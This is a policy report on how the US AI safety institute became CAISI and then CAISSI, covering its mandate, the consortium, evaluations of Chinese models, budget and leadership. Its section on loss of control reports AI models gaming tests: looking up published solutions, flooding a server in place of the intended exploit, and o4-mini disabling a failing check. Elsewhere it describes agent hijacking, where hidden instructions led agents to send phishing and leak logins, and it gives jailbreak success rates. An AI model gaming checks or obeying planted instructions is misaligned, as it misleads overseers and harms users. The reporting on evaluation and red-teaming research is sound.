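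The reported change to the institute's research agreements matters more for its functions, but the evidence for it is less direct. Companies, universities and other groups in the institute's consortium work with NIST under these contracts. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) repeats a Wired report that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and had told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Genevieve Smith, who directs a programme on responsible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, was criticising the change.

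NIST's own documents confirm the deletions. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the consortium's founding notice, lists 17 areas of expertise that members could offer, including all three terms that Wired named. The version that NIST updated in October 2026 lists 11 and omits those three terms. It also omits "Trustworthy AI", "Socio-technical methodologies", "Human-AI Teaming and Interaction" and "AI Red Teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults), and adds one area, security vulnerabilities. The lists do not show when the terms disappeared, and the later one does not mention ideological bias, so both the early date and the new instruction rest on Wired's report. If the date is right, NIST dropped the language of safety and fairness at least two months before Lutnick announced the new name.

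In late May, Axios reported that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, with largely unchanged duties. Some officials were still willing to use the word "safety" then, and the planned name changed very late. Axios's account of the duties came from one source, who had seen an early draft of the press release, so it is unclear how many duties officials rewrote in the last few days before the renaming.

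### Lutnick's statement against the founding mandate

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is the closest thing CAISI had to a founding document. It is about a page long and uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. The table compares its clauses with what the institute had previously promised or done.

| Lutnick's clause | Before June 2025 | Result |
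|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 | Kept |
| Unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly cyber, biological and chemical | Tests of cyber and biological skills in 2024 | Kept, with chemistry added by name |
| Industry's main point of contact in government | The same role in Biden's memorandum of October 2024 | Kept |
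| Guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help with voluntary standards | Guidance and standards for safety, security and testing | Kept, without safety |
| Coordination with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Help from security and health agencies in the 2024 tests | Kept and widened |
| Assessment of American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of competition | Not in the launch mandate | Added |
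| Search for backdoors, covert behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not in the launch mandate | Added |
| Guarding against foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international standards | Building common practice with allied institutes | Reversed |
| No clause | Bias, privacy and other societal harms | Absent |
| No clause | Detection of AI-generated content | Absent |
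| No clause | Loss of control (marginal before) | Absent |
| No clause | The consortium of outside groups | Absent |
| No clause | Publication of results | Absent |

The institute's 2023 launch mandate did not make it a contact point for industry, but Biden had made it the industry's "primary port of contact" before the renaming, according to MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI*. Lutnick kept this policy in nearly the same words, "primary point of contact", under a heading that promised to transform the institute.

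The clauses on testing also draw heavily on Biden's memorandum, which had likewise specified that tests be voluntary and unclassified. Lutnick left out its provision that the tests take place before a model's release. American agencies were still reviewing unreleased models in September 2026, however, when the White House asked companies to withhold those models from the British institute until the reviews had finished.

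Lutnick's statement that CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, may have mattered more. Testers can show that a model finds a flaw in a program or explains a step in making a toxin. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate, because the fear mostly concerns systems more capable than those available for testing. An official who wanted to end work on it could cite the word "demonstrable" without mentioning loss of control. But Lutnick's examples did not rule out other risks, and by 2024 the institute was already measuring how well models improved other models, an ability that can be demonstrated.

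The search for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems comes closest to the missing subject. To find out whether a Chinese developer has hidden a backdoor in a model, a tester has to look for behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a model behaves well only while someone is watching. Methods for one problem could therefore help with the other, although Lutnick limited the search to adversaries' systems and described the danger as coming from a foreign government.

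In his best-known lines, Lutnick complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This misdescribed the institute, which could neither censor nor regulate anyone. Companies took part in its tests voluntarily, and several of the largest had asked Congress to make it permanent. But Lutnick also said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, which gave a body that tests products a duty to help their makers. British ministers had deliberately left that duty out of their institute's founding mandate in 2023. The American institute had already treated innovation as the purpose that safety served, so for CAISI the duty was a change of emphasis.

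Lutnick kept the work at NIST. A week later Craig Burkhardt, NIST's acting director, told the agency's advisory committee that CAISI would stay there and collaborate with its other AI programmes (NIST (2025)). The staff therefore remained in an agency concerned with measurement and standards, but Lutnick had given part of the development of voluntary standards to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which also shared the work on international standards.

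### Whether bias work ended or changed its meaning

Lutnick did not mention bias, whereas Kyle, in Britain, had told Parliament which parts of his department would deal with it. In other documents, American officials kept using the word "bias" but applied it to something else.

The institute's founders had used "bias" to mean that a system works worse for some groups of people than for others or repeats stereotypes about them. Smith gave examples from her own research. She and her colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Its answers to varieties other than standard American and British showed 9 per cent lower comprehension, 25 per cent more demeaning content and 15 per cent more condescension. In another study, AI image generators showed women in only 16 per cent of pictures of financial analysts, although women hold 43.9 per cent of such jobs in the United States.

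Trump used "bias" differently, to mean a political slant that developers put into a model. His order of late January 2025 called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the reported change to the research agreements echoed it. One suspected source of this slant is developers' attempts to correct bias in Smith's sense. An engineer who adjusts an image generator to show more female analysts would be reducing bias in Smith's sense but might be adding it in Trump's.

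The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 extended this second meaning. It recommended that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and free from ideological bias imposed from above. It also recommended that CAISI examine whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions and censorship, and that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The plan did not ask NIST to remove the framework's treatment of harmful bias as such. These recommendations are evidence of what the White House wanted, but they don't show whether NIST followed them.

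Smith argued that calling research on fairness "ideological" is itself a political position, and that the research rests on a large body of peer-reviewed work. Her case is strong for the dialect study, since almost nobody would defend a chatbot that understands some customers less well than others. The image study is more open to dispute. A critic could accept its figures and still ask whether a generator should match the present share of women in a job, show equal numbers of women and men, or follow its data, and measurement alone cannot answer that. This is a reason to separate measuring a gap from deciding what to do about it, but not a reason to stop measuring. NIST had measured such gaps for decades in its tests of facial recognition.

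In 2026 officials used the word "bias" in a third way. NIST's consortium now has a group called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, which works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. NIST says the group will look for remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use large language models with confidence. That list does not include bias, despite the group's name. The work might still help an analyst misled by a stereotype, but the group has no task concerning the people whom a biased system treats badly.

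The institute therefore dropped bias in its founders' sense of discrimination, and the administration gave the word a new meaning. The change mostly ended plans, since none of the institute's published joint tests had measured discrimination. The same testing skills could have served either meaning. A tester can send a model pairs of questions that differ only in the asker's dialect, or only in the politician they concern, and compare the answers in the same way.

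### Misinformation and AI-generated content

Misinformation was treated similarly. The Action Plan called for removing the word from the risk framework, yet Lutnick had told CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, and the intelligence group took up misinformation using that word. Government scientists could thus still study false or manipulative content when a foreign rival produced it or an intelligence analyst might believe it, but they had lost the broader brief to study its effects on the public.

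The detection of AI-generated content was a more prominent loss, because the Commerce Department had put it near the top of the institute's work in 2023. In March 2024, Kelly still described watermarking, which marks content so that people can tell synthetic from real, as a focus of the institute, according to Nextgov. The consortium's founding notice also listed guidance and tools for authenticating digital content among its nine tasks. Lutnick left the subject out, and none of the consortium's six groups in 2026 has it as a task.

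NIST may not have abandoned the subject. The Action Plan suggested that the agency consider turning an existing programme for evaluating deepfake detectors into a formal guideline for forensic evidence. The recommendation treated deepfakes as a problem for courts and did not mention CAISI. This fits the explanation that the institute dropped the task because NIST's older laboratories could do it. It also fits the explanation that the administration dropped work it associated with Biden's order, since the forensic programme had no such association.

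### The consortium

After the change of president, when both the institute's admirers and its critics could have lost their seats in the consortium, the consortium seems to have done very little for about a year. It then resumed work with a new purpose and most of its old membership rules.

The consortium's work was hard to follow from the start. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, even under Biden, when it grew from about 200 members to about 280. The Action Plan recommended using the consortium to work with industry on a science of measurement that would "promote the development of AI". NIST acted on this on 29 May 2026, when it renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium had kept "Safety Institute" in its name for almost a year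 after the institute itself had lost it, but this had not protected its work. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, said that activities were expected to "resume in earnest" that August.

The pause also affected work on chemical and biological risks, which Lutnick had named as priorities. One of the six groups announced a year later, in 2026, covers chemical and biological security, and NIST described it as "restarting" a group from the earlier consortium. If even this group had stopped, neglect or a shortage of staff explains the pause better than a campaign against work on safety.

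The other groups are mostly technical. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST passes to the private bodies that set them. Others design templates for documenting AI systems and look for gaps in the science of evaluation. The group closest to the old work on societal harms develops ways of assessing "the risks and impacts of AI" for an existing NIST programme called ARIA. That phrase could cover harm to particular groups of people, but the group's results, if NIST publishes them, would be a better guide than its title to whether it studies such harm.

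NIST did not expel anyone. Existing members had to accept amended agreements but did not need to reapply, and organisations from any country could still apply. The published rules show no sign of favoured groups gaining seats or critics losing them, as political-control theory predicted would happen. The rules on speech are stricter. Under the amended agreements, members may describe their participation in public only with a prescribed paragraph, and NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" against those who go beyond it. Members may also repost NIST's announcements. A member planning an opinion article, presumably about the consortium, should submit the draft to NIST for clearance.

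Some of this has an innocent explanation. The prescribed paragraph states that NIST does not endorse any product, and an agency that works with 280 organisations has good reason to stop them from advertising an endorsement. But the restriction also covers universities and advocacy groups with nothing to sell. In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The 2026 page repeats the rest of that sentence almost word for word, including "hub for interested parties", but omits those words. Only members now receive a complete list of activities.

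In 2023 the consortium's stated purpose was for members to help develop "safe and trustworthy" AI through the risk management framework. By October 2026 it was for them to support the development of "super intelligence", the term officials adopted with the second renaming, and the framework was no longer on the list of what members contribute to.

### Cooperation and competition abroad

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced plans for a global network of safety institutes, which her department intended to convene in the San Francisco area. Lutnick instead directed CAISI to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and work with the Information Technology Laboratory to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. This part of his instructions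 reverses the founding purpose most clearly, because it treats foreign governments mainly as a source of obstacles.

The earlier purpose had been partly commercial. According to Nextgov, Kelly's institute had talked to allies about a level playing field on which private companies could operate globally. Common tests help exporters, since a company that has passed one government's tests has less to fear from another's. A secretary who wanted fewer foreign rules could have concluded that the best approach was to cooperate with allied testers.

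Lutnick's announcement changed the purpose of international work more than the work itself. Three months later, Britain and the United States agreed to strengthen the partnership between their institutes, and the international network survived under its new name. The White House caused a serious breach with Britain a year later, over access to new models.

### How people read the change at the time

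Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Carson pointed to CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. He took this as a sign that the administration understood that innovation and security "must go hand in hand".

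Carson's organisation had helped to organise the 2024 letter asking Congress to make the institute permanent, so it had an interest in presenting the outcome as a success for both parties. In its announcement, it traced NIST's work on frontier AI back to the first Trump administration, which made the institute easier for Republicans to support. It also noted that the president's budget proposed to maintain funding for AI research. A few days earlier, Axios had emphasised that the administration wanted to cut NIST's overall budget. The two accounts could both be true, and it remained unclear how much money CAISI would get.

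In an opinion piece that Harvard's Kennedy School republished in part, Paulo Carvao (2025) thought that the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards but moved the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because CAISI was to hold AI systems to national security standards while such standards would no longer limit innovators. The contradiction disappears if Lutnick meant two sets of standards, Biden's and his own, but he did not say what the new ones were.

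Two months before the renaming, Smith had argued that the institute's work was really narrowing, calling the new research agreements an "abrupt change" from terms that had encouraged researchers to identify discrimination. She was looking at the work on fairness, which NIST had already removed from its agreements, while Carson was looking at the tests of dangerous capabilities, which Lutnick kept. Carson was largely right if the comparison is with what the institute published in 2024, because Lutnick's statement had a clause on every subject of those tests except software and AI development. Compared with the 2023 mandate, though, the narrowing was real, and it also removed the work on AI-generated content and the promise of an open consortium.

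Carson added that lawmakers still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority to do its job, a condition that applied on either reading. Lutnick's statement included no budget or staffing figure, and Congress had still not passed a law setting out the center's duties.

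## American model testing after the first renaming

On 30 September 2025, less than four months after Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI, the center published a comparison of Chinese and American AI models. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and by the end of July 2026 it had published four more such evaluations. All five focused on Chinese models and used American models as the standard of comparison.

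| Published | Chinese models | Result on capability | Other subjects | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American model on almost every test | Cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, adoption | Tested |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at its release, behind the American leaders | Adoption | Tested in four languages |
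| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | Cost | No result |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Level with an American model six months older, or four months older in cyber | Hijacking, safeguards | No result |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Far below the leading American models in cyber, the only field tested | Safeguards, briefly | No result |

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini also cost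 35 per cent less on average for similar results.

The gap was wider in the security tests. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and copied out users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

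Lutnick said the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests do not support so broad a claim, because they covered a single Chinese company and are no reason to expect the same weaknesses in a French or Canadian model.

### How CAISI measured political content

In the political test, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and compared the answers with Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models. This ratio does not show how often either group did so, but it implies that the American models also repeated some.

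When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking that autumn, it published a "CCP alignment score", which is easier to interpret. This is the average percentage of the Party's talking points that a model agrees with when answering a question from the set. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but 7 per cent in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set since September, so the new scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

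CAISI called high scores "censorship", although agreeing with a government's line is different from refusing to discuss a subject. Trump had defined bias as a slant that developers build into their models, and CAISI could have written similar talking points for American parties or companies, but it published a measure only of the Chinese government's slant. The three evaluations of 2026 have no political score, perhaps because the staff considered this work less important than Lutnick's mandate suggested, or because they lacked the time.

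### Measuring the gap

CAISI also had to combine many test scores into one measure of how far behind a model was. It borrowed item response theory from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of five subjects equal weight.

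On the resulting scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. At those scores, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 had an even chance. Overall, V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures made V4 look about as capable as American models that were two months old. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. The scores below, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), show how much that choice affects the results.

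| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive (cyber, public) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (cyber, public) | 21.4 | No score | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
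| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones in science and mathematics but score little more than half as high on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers cannot have trained their models on its problems. That probably explains some of the gap, but the Chinese models also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public. They may be weaker at long tasks that require software tools.

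CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which answers the suspicion that its staff picked the tests on which V4 did worst. Outsiders still cannot check private tests, and an average over five subjects depends on how they are weighted. The estimate fits reasonably well with British work. UK AISI found open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and CAISI separately estimated a cyber lag of about four months for GLM-5.2.

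Some of these results were unwelcome to an administration that wanted to show American dominance. The American model had been cheaper in 2025, but in 2026 V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. CAISI included this cost comparison in its key findings.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 was also hard to hijack. None of the 31 publicly known attacks CAISI tried on it worked, though an automated system that kept generating new attacks succeeded sooner than it did against the American closed models. The model's safeguards were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious cyber purpose but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less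 often than other Chinese models but far more often than American ones. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but did not check their accuracy, so the result does not show how much they would help someone make a weapon.

The comparison of safeguards also favours the American companies in one respect. CAISI tested their models with the companies' extra filters, as the public uses them, and tested the Chinese models without such filters, as they would run on a user's own computer. Both setups are realistic, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals anyway.

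CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and released it on 17 July (CAISI 2026), although the administration had halted CAISI's public reports in June. Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network along a 32-step route, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole route in one of ten attempts.

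On ExploitBench, the most serious kind of success is running code of the model's own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the strongest models did it in 20 of 41 tasks on average. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on this test in the joint report and 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own assessment, so a gap of two or three points between models means little. The test network had no defenders, and the testers had planted a route through it. Two months before the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British, the two institutes were still testing models together, as they had in 2024.

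### Standards, purchasing and guidance

CAISI's work on methods and standards moved towards AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software, browsing the web or sending messages without a person approving every step. Through the AI Agent Standards Initiative of February 2026, NIST wants to ensure that people adopt agents "with confidence" and that agents work securely on their users' behalf and can operate with one another. Adoption and compatibility mainly help companies sell agents. Including them alongside security matches Lutnick's instruction to "enhance" American innovation as well as evaluate it.

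An agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, may give CAISI's tests more practical weight. Under the agreement, CAISI helps evaluate models that the government buys for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. A company can ignore a voluntary test, but a poor result matters more if a customer sees it. The Action Plan had also recommended that agencies buy only models free of ideological bias, so CAISI could come to measure political bias in American models through its role in purchasing.

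The center also continued its less prominent technical work. It published guidance on the statistics of evaluation, NIST AI 800-3, arguing that testers should state which statistical model they use to analyse results. NIST AI 800-4 covers the monitoring of AI systems after release and draws on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. Some testing work went to other parts of NIST. The agency's Technology Test and Evaluation Division is launching a testbed for researchers, and providing test environments was one of the original institute's tasks when it launched in 2023.

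### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, raising the number of American developers with such agreements from two to five. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* identifies those priorities as Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan but does not list the changed terms.

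In 2024 the institute and the companies planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The stated aims of the 2026 agreements are to support "voluntary product improvements" and to help the government understand what AI can do and where international competition stands. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Developers often hand over models with their safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. Staff from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes.

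NIST added that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Before that date, the American body had published reports on about eight models, counting the joint tests of 2024 and every Chinese model. Some of the remaining evaluations may be of American models that appear in those reports only for comparison, and the others have no public report. NIST did not define "evaluation," so the figure could refer to 40 models or to several rounds of tests on a dozen.

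Little outside evidence shows what the unpublished tests achieved. Transformer found that the two company safety documents that credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities credited CAISI with none, though CAISI may have reported flaws privately or in classified form. The number of pre-deployment tests grew after the renaming, but their results became harder to see.

### Loss of control under other labels

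Lutnick's mandate had no clause on loss of control, and none of the main findings in the five evaluations concerns it. The closest test the institute published in 2024 measured how well a model could improve other machine-learning models. CAISI's list of tests for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, covers cyber attack, software, science, mathematics, hijacking and safeguards, but includes no equivalent. This is weak evidence that the work stopped, because such a test would make more sense in a report on a leading American model, and CAISI publishes scores for those models only as comparisons.

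The closest published work is a study of cheating that CAISI described in November 2025. Its staff used an AI model to search the logs of past tests for agents that got the right result in the wrong way. GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had looked up published solutions to hacking puzzles. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a particular software flaw but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. o4-mini switched off a failing software check instead of fixing the bug that made it fail.

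Successful cheating was rare. CAISI's staff found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 software tasks by fitting its answer to the test. Failed attempts were much more common, and every model in the comparison had tried to guess the answer to at least one hacking puzzle without solving it. CAISI treated cheating as a measurement problem and published the evidence because cheating makes scores misleading. Alignment researchers need the same evidence for another reason, since they would worry that a capable system had pursued the score instead of what people wanted.

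Agent hijacking is less closely related to loss of control. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls it "a key area of focus". CAISI staff worked with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers to analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was rare. The danger in these experiments comes from a human attacker, whereas loss of control can happen without one. Limiting what an agent may do without permission would help against both, so hijacking research contributes to the control of AI systems even though it doesn't examine whether a system might have aims of its own.

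Some of the staff who would care most about that question remained. Transformer reported that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had led the institute's AI safety work under Biden, was still "head of AI safety" in July 2026, 13 months after the center dropped "safety" from its name. CAISI's notices name only one team, Applied Systems, a title broad enough to cover almost any subject. Some staff and useful methods survived, but the published work addresses only peripheral aspects of loss of control. Organisational-interest theory allows for work to continue under another label, but the cheating study is the only good example.

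In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump told defence and intelligence bodies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This instruction did not give CAISI a research task.

### Money and staff

Accounts of CAISI's budget differ because some leave out a loan. Congress gave the center $10 million for 2026. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, lent it another $10 million, which it is spending over two years. Transformer adds half of the loan to the appropriation, for a total of about $15 million a year.

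The same difference explains most of the disagreement about how much larger the British institute's budget is. That budget is about £66 million a year, or roughly $90 million. This is six times $15 million, close to Transformer's "almost six times", and nine times $10 million, closer to the ratio of eight that WSOC-TV gave. The higher ratio is the better guide to the future, because CAISI will fall back to $10 million when the loan runs out unless Congress replaces the money. Neither ratio includes the £120 million that British ministers added in October 2026.

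Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. That May, the New York Times reported that UK AISI had roughly 100 employees, which would mean CAISI had about 30 at most, no more than the American institute had when Trump took office. Meanwhile, CAISI's agreements with developers had grown from two to five, and it had begun work on Chinese models, procurement and standards for agents.

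Members of Congress have proposed more money for CAISI, so far without result. In late June 2026 the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but the House appropriations committee's spending ceiling prevented them from proposing it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought that $20 million would let CAISI do its present work "maybe a little bit better". Jay Obernolte, who also co-sponsored the 2024 bill, and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would authorise $100 million, about as much as UK AISI spent before its October increase.

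### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered officials to arrange for the government to examine the most capable models before release. CAISI had been doing this for two years, but the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), did not mention it and gave the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers and classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber attacks.

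The three agencies must consult several other officials on the design, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. This is the center's only formal link to the framework. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting a shorter list of officials that omits the Commerce Secretary. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, shows that even the consulting role was added after a May draft that gave Commerce no part.

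The May draft would also have given the government up to 90 days with a model, though some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order gives it up to 30 days before a developer shares a covered model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Trump ruled out compulsory licensing and provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if big developers stay out, and that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump revoked.

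Officials finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He also spoke of working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere". CAISI may therefore do more under the framework than Trump's order required. Transformer had noted reports in July that it would have a "crucial" role. Because the text is unpublished, nobody outside the process can tell whether CAISI's staff run tests, advise the NSA or only receive the results.

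Supporters of the secrecy argue that the framework's real use is giving the government early knowledge of new cyber weapons. A Semafor columnist made that case in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, adding that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, replied in effect that the government need not choose between secrecy and disclosure. For decades, American export rules have published the thresholds that trigger a product review, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

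The order covers only cyber attack. Biological testing before release therefore still depends on CAISI's own agreements, and a developer with a new model may have to deal with both CAISI and the NSA. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors, and that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. That would give NIST a public task in the framework, similar to work it has done for more than a century.

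## Who controlled the American center in 2026, and its second renaming

CAISI kept testing models throughout 2026, but people outside it decided who would run it and what it could publish. The evidence about who gave which order is uneven. Officials confirmed some events or left traces of them on government websites, while other accounts come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Confirmed or visible | Known only from unnamed people |
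|---|---|---|---|
| 20–23 April | Collin Burns loses the directorship after four days | Commerce chose Chris Fall as director | The White House forced Burns out |
| May | A notice of new testing agreements disappears | The notice went missing | The White House ordered its removal |
| June | Public model assessments stop | Two came out in July | White House officials ordered the halt |
| 20 July | Fall resigns | Commerce confirmed it and named an acting director | His appointment was always temporary |
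| 13 August | A House Democrat asks why the reports stopped | The letter is public | Nothing |
| By 12 October | CAISI becomes CAISSI | The new name is on NIST's website | Nothing |
| 12 October | The press reports that three officials will move to the White House | Nothing | The whole plan |
| 8 November | The press reports that staff answer informally to a White House office | Nothing | The whole arrangement |

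### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director on a Monday, and the White House had pushed him out by that Thursday, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a supply chain risk.

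The Commerce Department gave a different account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the department's hiring formalities when it picked someone else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two accounts disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had begun work. Later reports by the Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press are closer to the Post's version, but the motive is still unnamed officials' inference. Despite the quarrel with Anthropic, the NSA was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model that same week.

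Fall was an experienced manager of government research. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and before that had spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and three in the White House science office, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*

### The missing notice and the halt to public reports

The center's notice of its new testing agreements with three developers disappeared in May, the same month it was published. Transformer attributes the removal to the Commerce Department, which did not explain it. A June Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times in India as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says that White House officials told the center to take the notice down while they finished an executive order on testing. Both accounts could be true if the White House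 gave the instruction and Commerce carried it out. Neither suggests that officials cancelled the agreements. NIST's online news list still omits the notice, although it includes the DeepSeek evaluation from the start of May and the consortium's relaunch at the end of the month.

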